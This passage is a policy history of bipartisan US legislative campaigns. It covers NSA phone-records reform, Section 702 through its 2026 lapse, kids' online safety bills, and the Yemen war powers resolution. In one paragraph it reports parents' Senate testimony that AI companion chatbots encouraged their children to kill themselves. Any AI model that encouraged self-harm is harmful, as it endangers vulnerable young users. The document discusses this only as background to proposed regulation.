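Obama soon moved toward the reformers. In January 2014 he told the NSA to get a court's approval for each phone number it used to start a search, and to follow contacts for two steps instead of three. In March he proposed leaving the records with the phone companies. The campaign now had the administration's support, but it also had to negotiate the text with the intelligence agencies. The House passed a bill in May by 303 votes to 121, after late changes led some of its original sponsors, including Amash, to withdraw their support.

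Patrick Leahy of Vermont, the Democratic chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote a stricter version. On November 18, 2014, it got 58 votes for cloture, two short of the 60 it needed. Four Republicans supported it, among them Mike Lee and Ted Cruz. Rand Paul of Kentucky, the Senate's best-known libertarian, voted no because the bill would also have extended other Patriot Act powers. Mitch McConnell, who was about to become majority leader, urged Republicans to oppose it, citing the threat from the Islamic State. Opponents risked little by voting no, since Section 215 would not expire for more than six months.

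### How the expiry date gave reformers leverage

Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, 2015. Defenders of bulk collection needed a new law to continue it past that date, and 41 senators could block that law.

Congress could renew the power unchanged, renew it with new limits, or let it lapse. McConnell wanted an unchanged renewal and introduced a bill to extend the power to 2020, but he preferred a limited power to none. Paul and a few others were willing to let it lapse. If the reformers could block an unchanged renewal until the deadline, McConnell would have to choose between accepting limits and losing the power.

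On May 7, a federal appeals court in New York weakened his position by holding in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 had never authorized bulk collection. Judge Gerard Lynch reasoned that the government read "relevant" so broadly that the word no longer set any real limit. The court did not decide whether the program violated the Constitution, and it did not order the NSA to stop, because Congress was about to debate the matter. But renewing Section 215 unchanged would have left the program in legal trouble.

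Six days later the House passed the USA Freedom Act by 338 votes to 88. In the Senate, Paul spoke for ten and a half hours on May 20 to use up time. Shortly after midnight on May 23, 57 senators voted to take up the House bill, three fewer than it needed. McConnell then tried to extend the power unchanged for two months but got 45 votes, also too few. Paul and two Democrats objected to shorter extensions as well, and the Senate left for a week's recess.

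Senators returned on Sunday, May 31, hours before the deadline. McConnell now supported taking up the House bill, and the motion passed 77 to 17, with 20 more votes than the same text had received eight days earlier. Some of the new supporters hoped to weaken the bill, but the Senate rejected their amendments. Paul refused to let his colleagues shorten the debate, so Section 215 lapsed at midnight. On June 2 the Senate passed the bill 67 to 32, and Obama signed it that evening.

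Paul's delay helped because it convinced senators that a lapse would happen. The delay alone could not have produced a law, and Paul himself voted against the bill. The House had already passed an alternative that the president would sign, which gave the defenders something to accept. Campaigners for an AI pause have no similar expiration date to use as leverage.

### What the law changed

After a six-month transition, the NSA stopped bulk collection on November 29, 2015.

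| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the full set of records | The NSA, for five years | The phone companies |
| What the NSA received | Records of customers' calls in bulk, every day | Records linked to a particular person, account or device |
| What the court approved | Bulk orders and, from 2014, each starting number | Each starting number or other search term, except in emergencies |
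| How far analysts could follow contacts | Three steps, or two from 2014 | Two steps |

Under the new law, if the NSA suspected that a member of a terrorist group was using a certain phone, it had to explain its suspicion to the court. If a judge agreed, the phone companies would supply the records of that phone's calls and then the records of its contacts' calls. Even so, in 2017 the NSA received about 534 million call records, including duplicates, under orders covering 40 targets.

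The law also banned bulk collection under two related powers. It allowed outside lawyers to argue for privacy before the surveillance court in important cases and required the government to publish the court's major opinions or summaries of them.

The act left most of Section 702 unchanged, including the FBI's practice of searching the collected messages for Americans' names without a warrant. It also didn't restrict agencies' spying abroad under a 1981 presidential order. Agencies could also keep buying personal data from commercial brokers.

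Amash voted against the law, as did Thomas Massie of Kentucky, another Republican sponsor of the 2013 amendment. In the Senate, Paul voted no along with Bernie Sanders and Tammy Baldwin on the left. Amash accepted that the bill would end the phone program in its existing form, but he thought it would authorize other large collections of records just after the appeals court had ruled that Section 215 did not allow them. The bill required a "specific selection term" for each request and defined the phrase more loosely for other business records than for phone calls. Amash feared that judges would treat any request meeting that definition as relevant. He also pointed out that Section 215 would expire if Congress did nothing.

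Supporters could fairly reply that a lapse would not have banned bulk collection under the related powers, and that McConnell could have tried again for an unchanged renewal after the next terrorist attack. Still, the objection shows how much the reform had changed since 2013, when the Amash-Conyers amendment would have cut off the program's funding. The 2015 law gave the NSA a replacement for the program.

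### The replacement fails and Section 215 lapses

In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had received under the replacement program since 2015, because phone companies had sent some that it had no authority to hold. It shut the program down in early 2019. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog in the executive branch, found that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and had given the FBI unique information only twice.

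Section 215 came up for renewal again and lapsed on March 15, 2020. In May, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, proposed requiring the government to get a warrant for Americans' web browsing and search histories. Their proposal got 59 votes, one short of the number needed. The Senate then voted 80 to 16 to pass a renewal with other privacy changes.

Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to his 2016 campaign, threatened to veto the bill, and many progressives thought its privacy protections were too weak. Pelosi, by then Speaker of the House, withdrew it. Congress has never restored Section 215. The FBI returned to an older, narrower records law, though it could still use the expired power for investigations begun before it lapsed. Left and right had stopped a renewal without agreeing on a replacement, much as a later coalition defeated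 a proposed freeze on state AI laws.

### A tie over Section 702

The reformers' larger goal was to require a warrant for searches of Americans' communications collected under Section 702. The House voted to deny money for warrantless searches in 2014, by 293 to 123, and again in 2015, by 255 to 174. Negotiators dropped the provision from the final spending bills both times. The House rejected it in June 2016, days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando.

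The closest vote came on April 12, 2024, when Section 702 was about to expire. Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, offered an amendment to require a warrant, with exceptions for emergencies and some cybersecurity searches. It failed on a tie, 212 to 212, with 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats in favor. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, voted no. He had favored such limits as a member of the Judiciary Committee and said classified briefings had changed his mind.

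The House then renewed Section 702 by 273 votes to 147, so at least 65 of the members who had voted for a warrant requirement did not vote against a renewal without one. The sunset clause gave reformers less leverage than in 2015 because many of them were unwilling to let this power expire. Conservatives did get the renewal shortened from five years to two, so reformers would soon have another chance. In the Senate, a narrower warrant amendment failed 42 to 50.

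Five days after the tie, the House voted 219 to 199 for a bill to stop the government from buying data it would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on the bill, and no deadline forced it to.

### The lapse of 2026

When the two years ran out in April 2026, House Republicans tried and failed to pass a five-year renewal in the middle of the night. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reports that Congress then extended the deadline by ten days. On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The bill included monthly reviews of the FBI's searches for Americans' information and criminal penalties for deliberate violations, but reformers still wanted a warrant requirement. Congress extended the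 deadline again, to June 12.

On June 5 the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House bill. Lee, Paul, Josh Hawley of Missouri and four other Republicans voted no, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*. Most of the opposition came from Democrats, and much of it was new. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a loyalist who ran a federal mortgage agency, as acting director of national intelligence (DNI). Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, says Democratic support for renewal collapsed because of the choice. Republicans worried too, and McDaniel (2026) quotes John Thune, the Senate majority leader, as saying, "We don't need a weaponized DNI."

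The lapse of Section 702 had other causes. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames Trump for tying renewal to a voting bill he could not pass. *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. On June 11 Wyden blocked a quick extension in the Senate, and his own version with privacy protections also failed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate’s Latest Attempt to Renew Spy Power Tool Blocked on Floor* (2026). The House rejected another extension that day by 198 votes to 218, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026). Section 702 expired the following night.

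Surveillance continued despite the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain in force until they expire, and lawmakers say the court approved a year of collection in March. That gives the government until March 17, 2027. After that, it would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Banner and Backbone reports that Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence after Pulte, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

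Democrats won both chambers in the 2026 elections, and supporters of Section 702 tried to renew it before the new Congress met in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta 2026) describes a Republican plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense authorization. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted a quick renewal because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702." Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

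Attaching the renewal to the defense bill would take away much of the reformers' leverage, because they would have to vote against the whole bill to stop the renewal. More than two dozen groups asked congressional leaders not to do this. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, they reminded conservatives of past surveillance of political campaigns and warned progressives about giving such powers to the Trump administration.

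In early December Section 702 was still expired, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and Congress had not adopted a warrant rule. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some lawmakers feared the defense bill would fail for the first time in decades, over the Iran war and the bill's price of more than $1 trillion.

### The security case

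Mike Rogers, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, made the main argument for the phone records program in 2013. He said that before September 11, the government missed contact between a terrorist overseas and someone living in the United States because it lacked this capability. He also said that the phone program and "the other program," meaning Section 702, had stopped 54 terrorist attacks in the United States and Europe.

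The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in January 2014 that it had found no threat to the United States in which the phone records program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The government's best example was the case of a San Diego taxi driver who had sent $8,500 to a militant group in Somalia. Defenders could still argue that the database was useful as insurance even when a search found nothing, but the same argument would justify collecting almost any kind of record about everyone.

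Section 702 is harder to dismiss. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Officials also say a warrant rule would prevent the FBI from following up early tips before it has probable cause and from quickly finding Americans whom foreign hackers have targeted. They point out that new internal rules cut the FBI's searches for Americans' information from about 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023.

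The 60 percent figure does not settle the dispute over warrants, because a warrant rule would leave the collection of foreigners' communications in place and restrict only later searches for information about Americans. Reformers can also cite serious abuses of those searches, including one that covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The officials' point about early tips is stronger, because a warrant rule would delay or prevent some legitimate searches. Published evidence does not show how many of those searches have stopped an attack.

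The risk from a temporary lapse is smaller. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told KIOS that it was not a "horrific risk" but that Congress was irresponsible to accept any risk it could avoid. Companies might refuse to cooperate while challenging the law. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center thought the surveillance court would resolve any challenge quickly, and companies that refused could face fines of $250,000 a day.

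### How much the coalition won

The USA Freedom Act affected almost everyone with a phone, but it changed only a small part of the surveillance system. The intelligence agencies also gave up little. Before Snowden revealed the phone program, some NSA officials had considered ending it because it was expensive and produced few results. Under the law, the agency even stood to gain access to records of more calls, because the old database had missed many cell phone records. Phone companies kept records they already had for billing.

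The law has lasted fairly well. Congress has not brought back bulk collection of phone records, and the later failures left the government with less power over business records than the law had allowed. But the government can now buy some kinds of data that it once needed an order to get. By these measures the act is a modest reform, though it did limit a power that the leaders of both parties had defended two years earlier.

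A warrant rule for Section 702 would be a larger victory because the agencies value the searches it would cover and have fought hard to keep them free of court approval. The coalition has sought this rule for more than a decade. It has won House votes on the rule and tied another, and in 2026 it helped let all of Section 702 expire, but the rule has not yet become law.

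## Child online safety bills, 2022 to 2026

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would make social media companies legally responsible for reducing certain harms to children. It passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, a wider margin than the First Step Act or the USA Freedom Act received there, but it has never become law. Its supporters had no expiring government power whose renewal they could use as leverage.

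### A legal duty to protect minors

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the Senate subcommittee that heard her testimony. They introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022.

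Blumenthal is a liberal and Blackburn is one of the Senate's most conservative members, but both blamed the companies for designing products that children find hard to put down. Parents whose children had died became the bill's best-known advocates, among them Tammy Rodriguez, whose daughter Selena died in 2021 at age 11. According to Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026), the parents' coalition spans the ideological spectrum, and Rodriguez had no background in this kind of campaigning.

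The bill's central provision is a duty of care. In ordinary negligence law, people who owe such a duty must take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. KOSA would apply this duty to the design of online platforms. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the current Senate text requires reasonable care in creating any design feature, so as to prevent and reduce specified harms to users under 17. These include sexual exploitation, eating disorders, suicidal behavior and compulsive use.

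Suppose a 14-year-old watches a few dieting videos. The platform's recommendation system, which picks whatever keeps her watching, sends her hundreds more, some promoting starvation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could argue that a careful company would have foreseen this and built the system differently. The company could answer that it had taken reasonable precautions, such as limiting how often the system recommends the same kind of video. The company would not have to stop her from searching for the videos herself.

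### How the drafts narrowed the duty

The 2022 draft would have required platforms to act in the best interests of minors and to prevent harm to their physical and mental health. It gave examples of harm, such as suicide and drug abuse, but did not limit the duty to them. State attorneys general, most of whom are elected politicians, could have sued companies they thought had failed in this duty.

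More than 90 civil liberties and LGBTQ groups opposed the bill that November. They feared that a conservative attorney general would treat information about gender identity or abortion as a threat to children's mental health. In 2023 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gave them more reason to worry when it spoke approvingly of keeping transgender content away from children. A video also circulated in which Blackburn named protecting children from transgender influence as a priority and then promoted KOSA. Her office said the two issues were separate.

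The sponsors replaced the open list with a fixed one in 2023, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill that July. But Axios (2023) reported that some lawmakers wanted more changes before a floor vote, mainly because of the LGBTQ groups' concerns. In February 2024 the sponsors limited the duty to design features, such as autoplay and recommendation systems, and let only the FTC enforce it. Several large LGBTQ groups, including GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, then dropped their opposition, but the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not.

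In December 2024, after the Senate vote, the sponsors worked with Elon Musk's social network X on another revision, this time to reassure conservatives. It barred the government from enforcing the duty on the basis of users' viewpoints. It also covered depression and anxiety only when they had symptoms a clinician could diagnose and were related to compulsive use. Under this wording, a company would have little reason to hide news about a war because it might frighten a teenager.

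### Why the House did not follow

Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, gave KOSA floor time a year after the committee had approved it. Rand Paul and Mike Lee on the right and Ron Wyden on the left cast the only three votes against it on July 30, 2024. All three had also fought the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. KOSA therefore also faced a small left-right coalition of opponents who distrusted broad government powers whichever party held them.

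House Republican leaders soon made clear they would not bring up the Senate's text. In September the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a version with a weaker duty of care, though members of both parties still had doubts. Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported the goal but found the details troubling. He and other Republicans worried that federal officials would use the law to censor conservative speech, including opposition to abortion.

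Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lobbied against the bill, as did NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google. Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed it. The opponents' lobbyists had an unusually easy argument to make, because Republicans could imagine a Democratic FTC going after anti-abortion posts, and Democrats could imagine a Republican one going after material for gay and transgender teenagers.

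That December, Meta announced a $10 billion data center in Louisiana, the home state of Johnson and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader. Some supporters of KOSA suspected a connection, but nobody has shown one, and House leaders had raised their objections months earlier.

Musk and Donald Trump Jr. endorsed the revised text the same month. Their support probably gave nervous Republicans more political cover than almost anyone else's would have, but Johnson still declined to schedule a vote, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

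### The House's own version

Blumenthal and Blackburn reintroduced KOSA in May 2025. House Republicans preferred their own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which the Energy and Commerce Committee approved along party lines on March 5, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026).

Safety advocates and state officials had three main complaints about the package: it overrode state laws on the same subjects, it let platforms off too easily if they claimed not to know a user's age, and it had no duty of care (Bernard, 2026, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*). Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chair, then negotiated a new text with Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat. They fixed the first two problems but left out the duty of care. The result was a bipartisan compromise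 of the older kind. House leaders changed or removed the most polarizing parts to win votes in both parties, as the privacy association IAPP notes.

Guthrie brought the bill up under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds vote, as the Congressional Record shows. The House passed it on June 29 by 267 votes to 117, only 11 more than it needed. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that 85 Democrats and 32 Republicans voted no.

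The table compares the KOSA section of the House package with the text that the Senate Commerce Committee approved on August 5.

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Keep reasonable policies and procedures to address listed harms | Take reasonable care in designing features, to prevent and reduce listed harms |
| Listed harms | Severe threats of violence; sexual exploitation; drugs, tobacco, alcohol and gambling; deceptive financial practices | The same, plus eating and substance use disorders, suicidal behavior, compulsive use, and some depression and anxiety |
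| When a platform counts as knowing that a user is a minor | It knew or should have known | It knew, or objective circumstances implied it |
| Services covered | Mainly social media | Also video games, messaging apps and video streaming that minors are likely to use |
| State laws | Overrides conflicting laws but allows stronger protections | Allows stronger protections |

By August the two chambers were close on preemption. The House text also preserved state laws on product liability and personal injury, but Bernard notes that critics still expected the text to make it harder to sue over harmful design.

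They remained far apart on the duty of care. Under the House bill, the 14-year-old could turn off personalized recommendations, and her parents could limit her time on the platform. But eating disorders are not on the House list, so the company would have no specific duty to build a system to make them less likely.

Blackburn called the House text "toothless" at the August committee meeting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). That understates the bill, which requires independent audits and protective default settings, neither of which federal law now requires. Lyn (2026) reported in *US House of Representatives announces bipartisan deal for kids online safety program* that Blumenthal had declared the bill "dead in the Senate" a week before the House passed it. Blumenthal and Blackburn said they would not support any bill without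 the duty of care.

When civil rights groups held out for a stronger prison bill in 2018, the president was eager to sign a prison bill, but no one with comparable power was pressing House leaders to accept the duty of care.

### Free speech and age checks

The civil liberties objection to KOSA is that it cannot separate design from content. An endless feed of pottery videos is unlikely to cause an eating disorder, because the harm depends on what the videos show. A duty to design against eating disorders therefore becomes pressure to suppress videos about eating. A company worried about liability might also hide videos that help people recover, because removing too much is less risky than facing a federal investigation.

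Paul argues that the duty would turn companies into content moderators directed by the government. Ibrahim (2026) defends him in the libertarian magazine Reason, arguing in *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt* that the duty could suppress lawful speech. The ACLU opposes both the House and Senate bills on First Amendment grounds.

The sponsors reply that minors could still search for anything they liked and that the bill forbids enforcement based on viewpoint. This is a good answer for features such as autoplay or messages from strangers, because a company can change those without considering what anyone has posted. It is weaker for recommendation systems, because their purpose is to choose content. Many parents think the worst harm comes from these systems, so leaving them out would defeat much of the bill's purpose.

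Some concerns on the left persisted. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, voted to send KOSA to the full Senate in August. He then warned that the bill could be "weaponized against LGBTQ+ young people" and said the Trump administration's FTC had increased his concern (Sen. Edward Markey's office, 2026). The sponsors had moved enforcement to the FTC in 2024 to ease this fear, but whether that helps depends on who runs the agency.

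A second objection concerns privacy. Joe Mullin wrote on Techdirt in June 2026 that companies facing complicated rules for minors would find it safest to check everyone's age, which could mean asking adults for identity documents or face scans. The sponsors point out that the bill expressly does not require age verification. The Congressional Research Service says some companies might verify ages anyway and others might give every user the same protections. Critics are right that the bill creates an incentive to check ages, but companies could comply without doing so.

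### The Take It Down Act

While KOSA was pending, Congress passed a different online safety bill almost unanimously. The Take It Down Act, sponsored by Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. The Senate passed it in February 2025 without a recorded vote, and the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2. Trump signed it on May 19, 2025.

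The bill grew partly out of the case of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager. When she was 14, a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and spread them on Snapchat. Her family spent about nine months trying to get them removed and succeeded after Cruz's office contacted the company. The law requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and to make reasonable efforts to find copies. Platforms had a year to set up a request system, which the FTC oversees.

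Most of the burden falls on the people who post the images, who face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms have to pay staff to handle requests, but they don't depend on these images for revenue, and the large ones already prohibited them. Meta and Google supported the bill. KOSA would cost them much more, because the features it targets keep users on the platform and looking at advertisements.

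Civil liberties groups had serious objections to this bill too. They said that 48 hours was too short to check whether a request was genuine, and that companies would delete lawful images to be safe. The law has no specific penalty for false requests. Trump told Congress that he would use it himself, saying that nobody got treated worse online than he did. Supporters answered that each request needs a signature and a statement of good faith, and that an image can spread widely while a company investigates. The dispute resembles the one over KOSA, but only two House members voted against this bill, so free speech concerns alone can't explain why KOSA stalled.

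The bill's narrow target is a better but incomplete explanation. The Senate had already passed an earlier version in December 2024, also without opposition, but the House never voted on it. In March 2025 Melania Trump began campaigning for the bill and held an event for it at the Capitol, and it became law within three months. The comparison is imperfect because the House had only a few weeks left to vote on the earlier version before that Congress ended.

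A similarly narrow companion measure would let victims sue over intimate images made with AI. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that it passed the Senate in January 2026, but the House had not taken it up by mid-November. A narrow bill seems to pass the Senate easily because no senator bothers to object. House leaders must still want to schedule it, and the first lady's support probably persuaded them to do so for the Take It Down Act.

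The law is a modest reform by the standards applied to the earlier laws. It helps people in real distress, but it covers one kind of harm and imposes little on the industry.

### A ban on AI companions for minors

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend, romantic partner or therapist. In September 2025 parents told a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley that chatbots had encouraged their children to kill themselves. The next month Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18.

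It goes further than KOSA. Companies would have to verify the age of every chatbot user, and asking for a date of birth would not be enough. Chatbots would have to disclose regularly to users that they are chatbots, not humans. A company could face criminal fines of up to $100,000 if it knowingly offered minors a chatbot that solicited sexual conduct or encouraged suicide.

This age check would apply to adults as well as children, and KOSA's sponsors insist that their own bill does not require one. Civil liberties groups object that people would have to identify themselves before asking a chatbot about an illness or a legal problem. Hawley and Blumenthal reply that companies have shown they can't be trusted to protect children voluntarily. The day after they introduced the bill, Character.AI, a leading maker of companion chatbots, announced that it would stop open-ended chats for users under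 18. The company was also facing lawsuits from parents, so the bill was not the only pressure on it.

The chatbot rules in the House's KIDS Act are much milder. According to Bernard's summary, a chatbot would have to tell minors that it is not a real person, give them suicide hotline details and suggest a break after three hours. In August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill by Cruz and the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz that would give parents controls over children's use of chatbots. Both bills would let children keep using the product that Hawley and Blumenthal want to ban.

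### The White House offer of June 2026

In June 2026 the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws for three years in exchange for passing KOSA, a federal age verification measure and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people against unauthorized AI copies of their voice or likeness, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). The child safety campaign had lacked a president with his own reason to want KOSA, and this trade could give it one.

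Blackburn led the negotiations, although she had helped defeat a freeze on state AI laws the year before. She was running for governor of Tennessee, and the NO FAKES Act mattered to Nashville's music industry. Limits on state AI laws were one of the technology industry's main goals in Washington, according to Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules*. The administration could therefore offer companies those limits in return for new duties toward children.

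But many people who wanted KOSA also wanted states to keep regulating technology. That same month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze in a separate House draft, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Free speech groups objected to the child safety half of the deal. Supporters of KOSA could previously back the bill without giving anything up, but the White House was now asking them for a concession on AI in exchange.

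The trade has not produced a law. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described a year of attempts to override state AI laws, and none of those attempts was a statute. Democrats take over the House in January, and the leading federal AI bill there is being rewritten to protect stronger state rules, so Democratic leaders are unlikely to accept the same terms.

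### What 91 votes measured

KOSA had 75 cosponsors when it left committee in August 2026, well above the 60 votes needed for cloture. On September 30 Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block, and Paul objected. Paul could not have stopped the bill alone if John Thune, the majority leader, had set aside time for an ordinary debate, but Thune had not done so before the Senate left for the elections. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) includes a photo of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, leaving a meeting in Thune's office that March, but what they discussed is not public.

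A recorded vote shows how many senators prefer a bill to nothing on the day they vote, but not how many would give up time on another bill to get it or accept the other chamber's changes. Voting for child safety in 2024 was also easy, because a senator with private doubts could vote yes, avoid an attack advertisement and leave House leaders to deal with the objections.

The First Step Act's 87 Senate votes were stronger evidence than KOSA's 91. By the time the Senate voted on the First Step Act, its sponsors had settled most of the hard questions with the White House, and the House was ready to pass the result. The Senate voted on KOSA before anyone had reached such a deal with the House. The margin may have made a deal harder, because the sponsors had little reason to settle for the House text after winning 91 votes for their own. In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage*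 (2026), the two sponsors cited the Senate's repeated support for a duty of care as a reason to keep fighting for one.

The support had some effect. The House's text improved between March and June, partly in response to critics who preferred the Senate's approach. The campaign has had more success outside Congress. In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle with most states. The settlement, which a court still has to approve, could cost Meta about $17 billion and would limit how minors use its platforms. Rodriguez welcomed it but told Connecticut Public that the country needs a law covering all the companies. Forty-five state and territorial attorneys general asked Congress on November 3 to pass the Senate version, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*.

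KOSA had not become law by the start of December 2026. Senators had included a different measure in their version of the annual defense bill, one by Hawley and Dick Durbin that would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms. AMAC's *Blackburn Launches Tennessee DOGE to Cut Waste and Fraud* reports that in November Blackburn still listed KOSA among the bills she wanted Congress to finish that year. If KOSA doesn't pass by January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

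Blumenthal will then need another Republican partner, because Blackburn becomes governor of Tennessee on January 17, according to Chalkbeat's *Sen. Marsha Blackburn elected Tennessee governor. What's next for schools?* (2026). The new Democratic majorities may not make his task much easier. House Democrats split 104 to 85 on the KIDS Act. The two main complaints about the bill are that it requires too little of companies and that it threatens free speech, which would take opposite changes to fix.

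## Two forced votes, on the Yemen war and the Epstein files

The sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act won 91 Senate votes but could not get House leaders to schedule their bill. Two other left-right coalitions got around congressional leaders by using procedures that force a vote. In 2019, one passed a resolution to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen, but Donald Trump vetoed it. In 2025, the other passed a bill ordering the Justice Department to publish its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, and Trump signed it after fighting it for months.

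### A fast track for ending wars

Saudi Arabia and its allies began bombing Yemen in March 2015 to drive back the Houthis, an armed movement with Iranian support that had seized the capital. The Obama administration refueled their aircraft in flight, shared intelligence and sold them bombs. The Trump administration continued this support, which Congress had never voted to authorize.

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto in 1973 to stop presidents from fighting wars it had not approved. Under that law and a 1983 addition, a resolution ordering troops out of a conflict is privileged, which means leaders can't leave it in committee. In the Senate, the committee has ten days to act. After that, any senator can move to bring the resolution to the floor, and opponents cannot filibuster, so a simple majority is enough.

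The House has a similar timetable, but its leaders can override it more easily. Major bills come to the House floor with their own rule for debate, and a majority can use that rule to remove the privileged status of an unrelated measure.

Bernie Sanders, Mike Lee and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced their Yemen resolution in February 2018. Sanders focused on the famine the war was causing, while Lee argued that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. On March 20 the Senate voted 55 to 44 to set the resolution aside. Ten Democrats voted with the majority.

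In October, Saudi agents murdered Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist who wrote for the Washington Post, inside the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. Trump stood by the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. On November 28 the Senate voted 63 to 37 to take up the resolution. Al-Monitor (2018) described the vote as a direct, bipartisan rebuke of the administration. The sponsors had gained 19 votes in eight months without changing the text much. The Senate passed the resolution 56 to 41 in December.

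House Republican leaders had already blocked a forced vote on Yemen in the House. In November, they used the rule for a bill about gray wolves to remove the privileged status of a Yemen resolution by Ro Khanna, a California Democrat. In December, they used the rule for the farm bill to do the same to all Yemen resolutions for the rest of that Congress. The farm bill rule passed 206 to 203, with five Democrats in favor.

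### Passage, veto and the policy that changed anyway

Democrats took control of the House in January 2019, and their leaders wanted the vote that Republican leaders had prevented. Before the House passed its own resolution in February, Republicans attached a statement against antisemitism, which Democrats did not want to be seen opposing. The Senate parliamentarian then ruled that the resolution had lost its privilege because of the unrelated language, according to The Intercept (2019).

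Senators therefore started again with their own text and passed it on March 13 by 54 votes to 46, with seven Republicans in favor. When it reached the House on April 4, Republicans tried to add language about boycotts of Israel, which would have sent it back to the Senate. This time Democrats voted the addition down, 228 to 194. The House then passed the resolution 247 to 175, with 16 Republicans in favor, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Khanna told the House that no war powers resolution had ever reached a president's desk.

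Trump vetoed the Yemen resolution on April 16. The Senate's 53 to 45 vote to override on May 2 fell 13 votes short of two-thirds of those voting. The Washington Times (2019) quoted Sanders calling the effort "the beginning of a bipartisan process" to take back Congress's responsibility for war.

Trump argued that American forces were not taking part in hostilities against the Houthis and that refueling had already stopped. He was right about the refueling, which the resolution counted as hostilities. The administration had ended it in November 2018, more than two weeks before the Senate's 63 to 37 vote, so the coalition got its most concrete demand before it had passed anything. Yemen's warring sides also agreed to a truce around the port of Hodeidah on the day of the Senate's December vote. Supporters of the resolution plausibly claim some credit for both, though Khashoggi's murder and United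 Nations diplomacy were putting pressure on the same governments.

After the veto, the resolution's supporters turned to the annual defense and spending bills, as Al-Monitor (2019) reported. They lost most of these fights, but the defense law of December 2019 banned refueling for two years. Joe Biden ended American support for offensive operations in Yemen soon after he took office in 2021. But his White House opposed a new Yemen resolution in December 2022, and Sanders withdrew it. In 2024 Biden resumed sales of offensive weapons to Saudi Arabia.

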